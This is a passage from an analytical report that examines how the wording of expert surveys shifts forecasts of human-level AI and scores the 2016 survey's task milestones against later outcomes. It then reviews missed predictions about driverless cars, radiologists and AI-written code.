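The other wording effect occurs even when the event stays the same. The question can give a number of years and ask for the probability, or give a probability and ask for the number of years. A consistent forecaster who answers 50% when given 20 years would answer 20 years when given 50%.

People who name years give much earlier dates than people who name probabilities. In 2023, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away when respondents named years (fixed probabilities) and 34 years away when they named probabilities (fixed years). The difference also appeared in 2016 and 2022. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities wording made the expected wait 57% shorter. When they accounted for both the wording and the respondents' backgrounds, only the wording significantly predicted the date.

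The effect is already visible in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. These are the medians that Adamczewski gives for 2023:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
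| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The 50% year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2043 when respondents are asked to name years and 2063 when they are asked to name probabilities. For full automation of labor (FAOL), it is 2093 under one wording, while under the other the median respondent gives only a 10% chance by 2073. Four groups of researchers, drawn at random from the same field and surveyed in the same month, gave very different answers to what should be nearly the same question.

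The effect of wording is just as clear for a single familiar job, so it does not come only from the vagueness of "every task". Among people who gave probabilities, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among people who named a year for the 50% chance, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has established why this happens. One possibility is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it eventually will. A person who suspects that HLMI may never come can answer the fixed-years question with a low probability, but has no sensible year to give for 90%. Some respondents entered enormous numbers of years, and the average answer was about 457,000 years. Others may have accepted the premise and named an ordinary year. The fixed years could also influence the answers, since someone with no firm view who sees 10, 20 and 40 years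 may spread their probabilities across that range.

Grace and colleagues again gave the two wordings equal weight. This is a reasonable way to avoid choosing between them, but it makes 2047 a compromise between two groups whose answers differ by 17 years, which is more than the combined estimate moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### The same answers with a different method

Adamczewski changed the method for turning the 2023 survey answers into a forecast. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, used the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of each respondent's points.

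| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for FAOL differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.) The 50% year is 26 years later than the published date for HLMI, even though it comes from the same survey answers.

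The flexible curves contributed almost nothing to this. They represent individual answers better, because some of the gamma curves fit poorly. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave it 99.98%. However, the worst errors were at the 10% or 90% points, never at the 50% point, and the combined forecast barely changed.

The choice between mean and median matters much more, because opinion is so lopsided. Suppose five people give FAOL a 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 95% chance by some year. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. The real answers for 2040 and 2060 are roughly similar, with most people near zero and a few much higher. For 2080 and 2100, there are two large camps, one near 0% and the other near 100%. For 2500, most respondents are almost certain that FAOL will have arrived, but a minority still gives it little chance, which keeps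 the mean below 80% until 2843. The median doesn't depend on how extreme a minority's answers are, so it starts below the mean, later overtakes it, and rises more steeply.

Respondents disagreed widely, even though the pooled forecast rises steeply, from 20% in 2048 to 80% in 2103. The middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is a better choice than the mean. He chose it because it gives the same result whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. With means, the two methods give different results. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000, compared with a median of 70, because a few people gave extremely large numbers.

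He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and that of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so the average barely changes when one forecaster's probability falls tenfold. For the same pairs, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. But if one person's forecast for a given year is exactly 0% or 100%, the group's result takes that value too, and the survey has many such people for almost any year. Replacing those forecasts with less extreme ones would fix this, but the result would then depend on which values were chosen.

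Pooling the two questions also has a large effect. More people had forecast HLMI, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both events equal weight. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, there is no good reason to discard the answers with later dates. But equal weighting is arbitrary, because a third version of the question from AI Impacts would have moved the pooled date again even if nobody's opinion about AI had changed. And if FAOL respondents were answering a different question, such as one about adoption, pooling mixes two forecasts that should be kept separate. Adamczewski rates his confidence in this step as only moderate.

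Adamczewski has a stronger point about reporting. He found evidence that other people have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the date for full automation, although Grace and colleagues gave the two equal prominence. Grace's first summary of the 2022 survey gave only the HLMI date, though she noted in the same sentence that this was a biased choice. A reader who has seen only "2047" does not know that similar researchers in the same survey gave 2116 for full automation, which should come no later than HLMI. Adamczewski would replace the single year with the statement that experts think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

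### Do researchers have a date in mind?

These results have two possible explanations. The surveys may be a poor measure of researchers' real opinions about when AI will outperform people, or most researchers may have no settled opinion and work out a number on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

The consistency of the results over time seems to be evidence that respondents have real opinions. Separate samples gave almost the same HLMI date in 2016 and 2022. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Some answers also change little when the question is reworded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four different questions about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes from AI got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three and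 10% for the other.

But the averages could be stable even if people's opinions are not. If thousands of people improvise an answer to the same question, with the same hints in its wording, the average will be much the same each time. This may also explain the agreement on extinction, because all four questions asked for an ordinary percentage and 5% is a natural choice for "unlikely but possible". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment on college graduates in which giving examples of the odds of other rare events lowered estimates of the danger from AI by a factor of nearly a million.

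In 2019, respondents gave the easier event practically the same date as the original one had received in 2016, and Walsh's survey had shown the same pattern. This weak response to definitions is harder to explain if people have a date in mind. Their answers seem to depend less on what the event is than on whether the question mentions jobs, or whether it offers them years or percentages. One would expect this from people who have a general feeling about advanced AI and turn it into a number when asked. It also fits the 2016 finding that a third of respondents had given the timing of HLMI little thought.

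Still, the 13-year move is hard to explain if the answers are just noise. The wording was nearly the same in both rounds, so any bias it introduced should largely cancel out when the rounds are compared. Researchers probably do have a sense of whether advanced AI is near or far, and that sense changed after 2022. The surveys are decent evidence of that change, though they are poor evidence for any particular year.

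A better test would ask the same people both questions and show them where their answers conflict. If most researchers then settled on one date and gave it again a few months later, they would have a stable opinion that a survey could measure. If they instead chose a date between their two answers, or moved toward whichever question came last, the date would depend mostly on how the survey was written.

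## The surveys' forecasts for single tasks, checked against events

The 2016 respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the survey's 32 milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Their near-term forecasts have held up fairly well, with about as many tasks achieved earlier than forecast as later. They expected mathematics to take until the middle of the century, which was decades too late.

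### What "feasible" means

The questionnaire asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Under this definition, it is much easier to show that a task was feasible than that it was not. A working system proves that the task was feasible, probably some months before anyone saw the system. If no system exists, the task may be too hard, or the big laboratories may not have tried it.

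Each forecast year is a median year, so even perfectly calibrated forecasters should see about half of the milestones arrive late.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 milestones against what laboratories had publicly achieved by February 2023. He used the forecasts for the first five and a half years, to allow for the year in the definition. He judged that ten milestones had happened, while the forecasts implied about nine. After revising his judgment on two milestones, he calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the respondents. The score would have been 0.26 if they had made every wait 1.5 times longer, and 0.29 if 1.5 times shorter.

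He concluded that the experts had done a fairly good job. But someone who had given every milestone the same 31% chance would have scored

(10/32) × 0.69² + (22/32) × 0.31² = 0.21

as well. That person would have known the overall pace of progress but nothing about which tasks would come first. Levermore's method was a little hard on the respondents, because he rounded their probabilities down, so their true score was probably somewhat better. Still, they were much better at predicting how many tasks AI would master than which ones. By 2023, AI was ahead of their forecasts in writing text and code, and behind in games and robotics.

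### Games

The earliest forecast was for *Angry Birds*, a game in which players knock down structures with a catapult. Respondents predicted that AI would play new levels better than the best humans within three years. In 2019, when the three years ended, human players were still beating the programs entered in the annual *Angry Birds* AI competition. University teams wrote most of those programs, though, so a large laboratory might have built one that beat the best humans.

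The poker milestone was to play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", and the forecast was 3.6 years, or about the start of 2020. In July 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported in *Science* that their program Pluribus had beaten elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands. Unlike in a tournament, every player started each hand with the same number of chips. But an amateur won the World Series in 2003, so the standard is not very high, and Pluribus probably met it.

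StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time, is harder to judge. The milestone required AI to beat the best human players at least half the time, and the forecast was six years. In October 2019, DeepMind reported in *Nature* that its program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on official servers. Top professionals could still beat it, and DeepMind then moved on to other work. AlphaStar fell short of the "best human players" standard, but the milestone may still have been "feasible" in time, because DeepMind could quite possibly have closed the gap before mid-2022 if it had wanted to. This was one of the two milestones on which Levermore changed his mind.

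Respondents expected AI to take 8.8 years to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual test set in March 2020, five years ahead of the forecast. The Go milestone is still open. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol before the survey began, so the survey question was about a program that could beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. The questionnaire included estimates of 50,000 games for Lee and 100 million for AlphaGo. Respondents expected such a program to take 17.6 years.

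### Language and code

Respondents expected AI to take eight years to translate about as well as a fluent bilingual person with no training in translation. In July 2024, almost exactly on schedule, Jianhao Yan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior professional translators. They tested only three language pairs, while the milestone covers "most popular languages", but they made a stricter comparison by using professionals rather than untrained bilingual people.

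The forecast for speech transcription was 7.8 years, or early 2024. The system had to match a typical person at transcribing varied accents in a noisy place. Late in 2024, the phoneticians Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff published a comparison in which OpenAI's Whisper did better than human listeners in most kinds of noise and about as well in pub noise. Their test did not cover a wide range of accents.

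AI was forecast to match a voice actor at reading aloud by 2025. Microsoft reported in 2024 that listeners rated speech from its program VALL-E 2 as highly as real recordings. The milestone is stricter because it requires that an expert listener be unable to tell the program from a voice actor, so it is unclear whether AI has met it.

The survey's forecast for when AI could write a history essay that would earn high grades in a high school class was 9.6 years, or the start of 2026. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. The task also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 were programs that looked for copied passages. A newly written essay passes these easily. If the term now includes software that looks for AI writing, the result depends on which detector the school uses.

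For code, the milestone was to write clear, efficient Python for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. Respondents expected this to take 8.2 years. OpenAI's Codex could do it in 2021, three years earlier than they expected. However, under the questionnaire's wording, the system would get only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists partway through sorting, and Codex had seen many copies of quicksort during training. Codex passed if this limit applies only to what the user types, but if it also applies to the training data, Codex was never tested on this milestone.

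### Songs and novels

Respondents expected AI to be able to compose and record a song good enough to reach the US Top 40 after 11.4 years, in late 2027. In November 2025, a song credited to the AI act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. Topping that chart takes far fewer sales than entering the main chart, so this does not show whether AI can produce a Top 40 song. Respondents expected AI to be able to write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list after 33 years, in 2049.

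Both milestones depend on buyers as well as on the quality of the work. A song may be good enough for the Top 40 but never get there because radio stations won't play it. The song forecast also depended on the wording of the question. According to Levermore, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of ten years, while those asked for the probability in ten years gave a median of 27.5%. Across the ten milestones he checked for this effect, asking for a probability gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two, so the effect is less consistent for single tasks than for HLMI.

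### Tasks for robots

Only three of the 32 milestones need a robot. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee within 5.6 years, by around the start of 2022. In October 2022, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and their partners presented SpeedFolding, a two-armed system that folded 30 to 40 garments an hour. They called this a large improvement on earlier robots, which had folded three to six. A store employee can fold a shirt in well under a minute, so the forecast was too early. When Grace and colleagues asked about laundry again in 2023, the new respondents still expected robots to reach the milestone within ten years.

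The forecast date for general-purpose robot hardware to build any LEGO set from its instructions was late 2024. In May 2025, a group at Carnegie Mellon University showed two robot arms assembling small models from a handful of brick types. This fell far short of the forecast task, which includes sets with gears, hinges and thousands of pieces.

The third robot task was to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets on two legs, which the respondents expected by early 2028. In April 2026, a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 kilometers in about 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. Nobody has staged the exact race the survey described, but the task is clearly feasible, about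 two years earlier than forecast.

So robots are not late at everything. Running repeats one movement on a predictable surface, and stronger motors and better balance are enough to improve it. Laundry and LEGO both require a robot to handle objects that bend, slip or fit together in many ways, and there the respondents were too optimistic. (Truck driving was in the survey as an occupation, not a milestone, and its forecast year is 2027.)

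### Mathematics

Respondents expected two mathematical milestones to take the longest of the 32. They forecast that AI would do publishable mathematical research after 43.4 years and match the best entrants in the Putnam competition after 33.8 years. The Putnam is a yearly exam for North American undergraduates, with twelve problems so hard that the median score is often close to zero.

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam. The best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen solutions. In December 2025, a program from the startup Axiom solved all twelve problems from the next exam, which were new, with proofs that a computer could check. Some took longer than the six hours that students get. The forecast year was 2050, about 24 years later.

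#### Forecasts for the famous problems

The 2023 survey added a harder task. The AI would receive a list of long-standing unsolved problems and have to "solve one without more input from humans". The question gave as an example the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by 2023. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing the task by 2050, and those in the December 2024 survey gave it the same chance by about 2054.

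Forecasters in 2025 expected somewhat faster progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The news site Aigazine gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

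Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, had a median of December 2035. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to expect an early success. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

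#### Navier-Stokes and Riemann

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a language in which computers can check every step.

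According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium problems on September 1. The effort grew from about 100 copies to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and solved Navier-Stokes in about 88 hours. Brown, who co-authored Pluribus and by then worked at OpenAI, said the team had not expected the model to solve any of the six.

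The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it together with the company's model Claude. The conjecture, made in 1859, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. People cannot yet follow the argument. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*.

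#### Which forecasts came true

The two proofs do not satisfy the same forecasts:

| Forecast | What it requires | Navier-Stokes | Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey: 50% by 2050 | AI solves a problem from a list without more human input | Yes, though some dispute it | No |
| LEAP: 60% by 2040 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus: 50% by December 2035 | AI works independently and a journal publishes the proof | Awaiting publication | No |

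The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not meet the survey's test because Alpöge took part in it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports his account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Navier-Stokes fits the survey's description almost exactly, since OpenAI gave its system a list of problems and the system solved one of them. But human ideas may have reached the model by another route. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI started its effort after hearing about their work,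 and that the company did not answer when he asked whether the model had trained on those drafts. OpenAI said that nobody had looked up user data to solve the problem, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from the two mathematicians' sessions had helped improve its models.

This matters more for deciding who deserves credit than for judging the forecast. Every mathematician learns from other people's work, and the survey's wording rules out human help only after the AI receives the problem. Respondents in 2023 expected the milestone to take 27 years. On that reading, it took just under three, so it came about 24 years early.

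Cost doesn't change this conclusion either. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing, but the definition of "feasible" allows for the budget of the richest laboratory. HLMI, by contrast, requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. Navier-Stokes has no human price for comparison, since no person had solved it. In ordinary research, a proof that costs millions of dollars would be far more expensive than hiring a mathematician.

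The 2016 survey's milestone for mathematical research is the hardest to settle. It required AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so it met the proving part of the milestone about 33 years before the forecast year of 2059. But people had posed those problems, and solving them does not show that AI can choose theorems worth proving, which is a different skill.

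Todd says he was wrong because he did not expect AI to master the hardest tests with known answers so quickly, and because he expected a bigger gap between those tests and original discoveries. Many of the surveyed researchers may also have expected a bigger gap, since they put the Putnam and publishable research ten years apart. DeepSeek's exam result and the Navier-Stokes proof were less than a year apart.

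### The milestones together

In the table below, "early" and "late" mean more than a year before or after the forecast year, which is counted from mid-2016. Each date marks the first clear public demonstration, so a task may have been feasible somewhat sooner.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome and source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Angry Birds*, better than the best players | 2019 | Annual AI competition, 2019: humans still ahead | Late |
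| Poker, well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | *Science*, July 2019: Pluribus beat professionals | On time |
| Fold laundry like a store employee | 2022 | Berkeley, October 2022: 30 to 40 garments an hour | Late |
| StarCraft II, beat the best half the time | 2022 | *Nature*, October 2019: above 99.8% of players | Undecided |
| Transcribe noisy speech | 2024 | Patman and Chodroff, late 2024: Whisper matched or beat listeners | On time |
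| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 2024 | Yan and colleagues, July 2024: GPT-4 level with junior professionals | On time |
| Simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI, 2021: Codex | Early |
| Build any LEGO set | 2024 | Carnegie Mellon, May 2025: small models only | Late |
| All Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind, March 2020: Agent57 | Early |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | Microsoft, 2024: matched recordings, but not with expert listeners | Undecided |
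| High school history essay | 2026 | OpenAI, March 2023: GPT-4 got the top exam grade | Early |
| Top 40 song | 2027 | Billboard, November 2025: first on a smaller chart | Undecided |
| 5 km race on two legs | 2028 | Beijing half-marathon, April 2026: faster than the human record | Early |
| Go with human amounts of training | 2034 | Not yet due | Undecided |
| Best-selling novel | 2049 | Not yet due | Undecided |
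| Putnam competition | 2050 | DeepSeek, November 2025: 118 of 120 points | Early |
| Publishable mathematical research | 2059 | Todd, October 2026: hundreds of open problems solved, all posed by people | Undecided; proofs early |
| Long-unsolved problem (2023 survey) | 2050 | The Pioneer, September 2026: Navier-Stokes | Early |

Of the eleven tasks due by mid-2026, three were early, three were on time, three were late, and two are undecided. That is roughly what well-calibrated forecasters should expect, although eleven tasks are too few to prove much.

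The forecasts for later dates look worse, but the comparison is biased against them. Events can already have shown a forecast for 2050 to be too late, but not yet too early. If respondents were far too optimistic about the best-selling novel, nobody will know for another 23 years. Even so, an error of 24 years on a 34-year forecast is very large, and the respondents in 2023 and 2024 made a similar error with much more evidence available.

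GPT-4 did both the essay and the translation tasks, and similar models wrote the code and the proofs. Researchers had not foreseen that training on huge amounts of text would produce such broad abilities, which explains much of the "early" column. This training helped far less with tasks outside text and code, such as *Angry Birds* and laundry.

### What this implies for the all-tasks date

Since HLMI requires every task, its chance of arriving by any year t can't be higher than the chance for the hardest one:

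P(HLMI by t) ≤ the smallest P(task by t) among all tasks.

If someone gives AI a 95% chance of outdoing mathematicians by 2040 but gives robots only a 40% chance of outdoing electricians by then, they can consistently give HLMI at most a 40% chance by 2040. Raising the figure for mathematicians to 100% would not change that limit.

In 2016, mathematical research looked like one of the last tasks machines would master, with a forecast date only two years before HLMI. The proofs of 2026 have largely removed that obstacle, and the date for HLMI now depends more on manual work. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 expected the opposite order, with a machine able to install the wiring in a new house after 17 years and to prove publishable theorems five years later.

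Some evidence still supports an earlier HLMI date. Researchers underestimated AI on the tasks they thought hardest, and they may be doing the same with wiring. AI that can do original mathematics may also help engineers design and train better robots, and Honor's runner shows that robot bodies can improve quickly. But the laundry and LEGO forecasts, the survey's only evidence about skilled handling of objects, were too early. The mathematics results are therefore a strong reason to expect AGI sooner if AGI only has to match people at mental work, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, but a weaker reason to expect HLMI sooner.

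### The 10% chance by 2025

The 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 is still the only published point on the 2016 all-tasks curve whose date has passed. It is a weak test of the 2061 median because many different curves pass through the same point. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves to the answers. A gamma curve with shape k = 1 that reaches 10% after nine years has its median after 59 years, in 2075, while one with k = 3 that reaches 10% at the same time has its median after 22 years, in 2038. Both curves give the same probability of HLMI by 2025, so the outcome can't favor either.

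The missed 10% does have one small effect. Someone who had fully accepted the 2016 curve, and who learned only that HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2025, should have lowered its chance of arriving by 2061 from 50% to

(50 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 44%.

Taken alone, the only test of the all-tasks forecast so far suggests a slightly later date. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2027. That will be the next test, and it will be just as weak.

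## Forecasts that came due too early: driverless cars, radiology and company leaders' dates

For near-term tasks, the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates that were too early about as often as too late. Carmakers, a future Nobel laureate and the heads of AI companies also set dates in these years, and most of their deadlines passed without the predicted event happening. Some of the events followed within months, while others are years late.

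### Driverless cars

In August 2016, Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, reported that sales to consumers would come later. eWeek quoted Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, as saying, "A driver is not going to be required." According to MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*, Ford had until then been modest in its claims about self-driving cars, and BMW had also promised one for 2021. For the plan, Ford bought a machine-learning firm, invested $75 million in a maker of laser sensors and set out to double its Silicon Valley staff.

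Neither company had such a car on the road in 2021. In 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company they had funded to develop the driving system. Amazon's Zoox began offering public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 in a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, nearly four years after Ford's deadline.

In October 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch". In April 2019 he said that Tesla would "for sure" have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not make the trip in 2017 and had no robotaxis in 2020. It opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee riding in each car.

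Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, so a vaguer forecast of driverless taxis somewhere by 2021 would have been right. The carmakers were wrong about their own products, and Musk was also wrong about how quickly the number of cars would grow.

Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. It provided 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator's count cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles, which makes each ride more expensive.

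Freeways have been harder for Waymo's cars. Three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California, on November 5, 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had in May after similar incidents. The pause affects a minority of Waymo's markets, since freeway service had reached only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

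Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that people had expected freeways to be the easiest roads for driverless cars because they have no crossings or pedestrians. However, a car that can't handle a situation on a city street can stop and wait for Waymo's remote staff to help, while stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous.

Waymo's overall safety record is still strong. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers across 270 million driverless miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. Even so, the record suggests driverless cars can be safer than human drivers on most city streets, a large part of what the carmakers had promised.

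### Truck drivers by 2027

The 2016 survey's forecast for truck drivers is not due yet. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2027 machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people.

*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) explains that trucking looked simple to automate because most of the work is highway driving along a known route. Yet many companies that tried it failed in the early 2020s. Aurora, one of the survivors, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. By June 2026, its autonomous trucks had covered 440,000 miles, and a large carrier had agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with its system. Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

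Aurora's mileage is too low to show that its trucks drive better than people. Large trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles, so even a poor driver would probably cover Aurora's 440,000 miles without one. Waymo had driven about 600 times as far when California barred it from freeways.

The cost of driverless trucks is also unsettled. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says Aurora aims to charge carriers at least $0.85 a mile for its driving system. A human driver costs about a dollar a mile in wages and benefits, according to the American Transportation Research Institute, so carriers might save money. But Aurora took in $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $270 million, so for now its investors pay most of the cost of the driving.

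The company that fits the driverless system to the trucks aims to increase production to a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). That could make driverless trucks cheaper than human drivers on highways by the end of 2027. But the survey asked about the whole occupation, which includes driving on city streets, working at loading docks and securing cargo, and 2027 looks too early for that.

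### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, would outperform radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take longer, at most ten years according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), so the deadline was either 2021 or 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that nobody on stage objected, including two other leading AI researchers.

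The number of radiologists has grown since then. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, cites a US count that rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. US radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. Experts in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* attribute the growth to an aging population and doctors ordering more scans.

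Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was therefore bad. A US doctor needs about five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist, so if hospitals had stopped training them in 2016, they would have begun to run short in 2021, when demand was rising.

His prediction about performance has held up better. Knowable Magazine describes radiology as by far the busiest area of medicine for AI, with software that equals or outperforms physicians. One of the best tests was a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, reported by Hernström and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, software rated the risk in each image, and only the riskiest went to two readers. This found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44%. Because a radiologist still looked at every image, the trial shows that software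 and a radiologist together can beat two radiologists, but not that software alone can.

The ledger marks Hinton's forecast as missed because the workforce kept growing. That rule tests whether AI replaced radiologists, but Hinton had said only that AI would outperform them. Gans separates the two claims and points out that Hinton's expertise covered the prediction but not the advice. In May 2025, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

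### Company leaders' dates

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most disputed of these forecasts in March 2025. He said that AI would be writing "90% of the code" in "three to six months", which meant by September 2025 at the latest, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

Dario Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took his forecast to mean 90% of all code produced. On that reading he missed the deadline, though nobody can measure the share precisely. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found after six months that the forecast had not come true. Google published one of the few available figures, putting its own share at just over 25% in late 2024.

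The forecast may have failed even at Anthropic. That autumn, Amodei said it had come true at his own company, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged this probably false in any straightforward sense. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic therefore reached the 90% mark at most about four and a half months late.

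The importance of the percentage is also debatable. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, Taylor graded Amodei's as false "in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. A model can write nine out of ten lines while people still decide what to build and correct its mistakes. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged Amodei's remarks more favorably a year later, as too simple but not far wrong.

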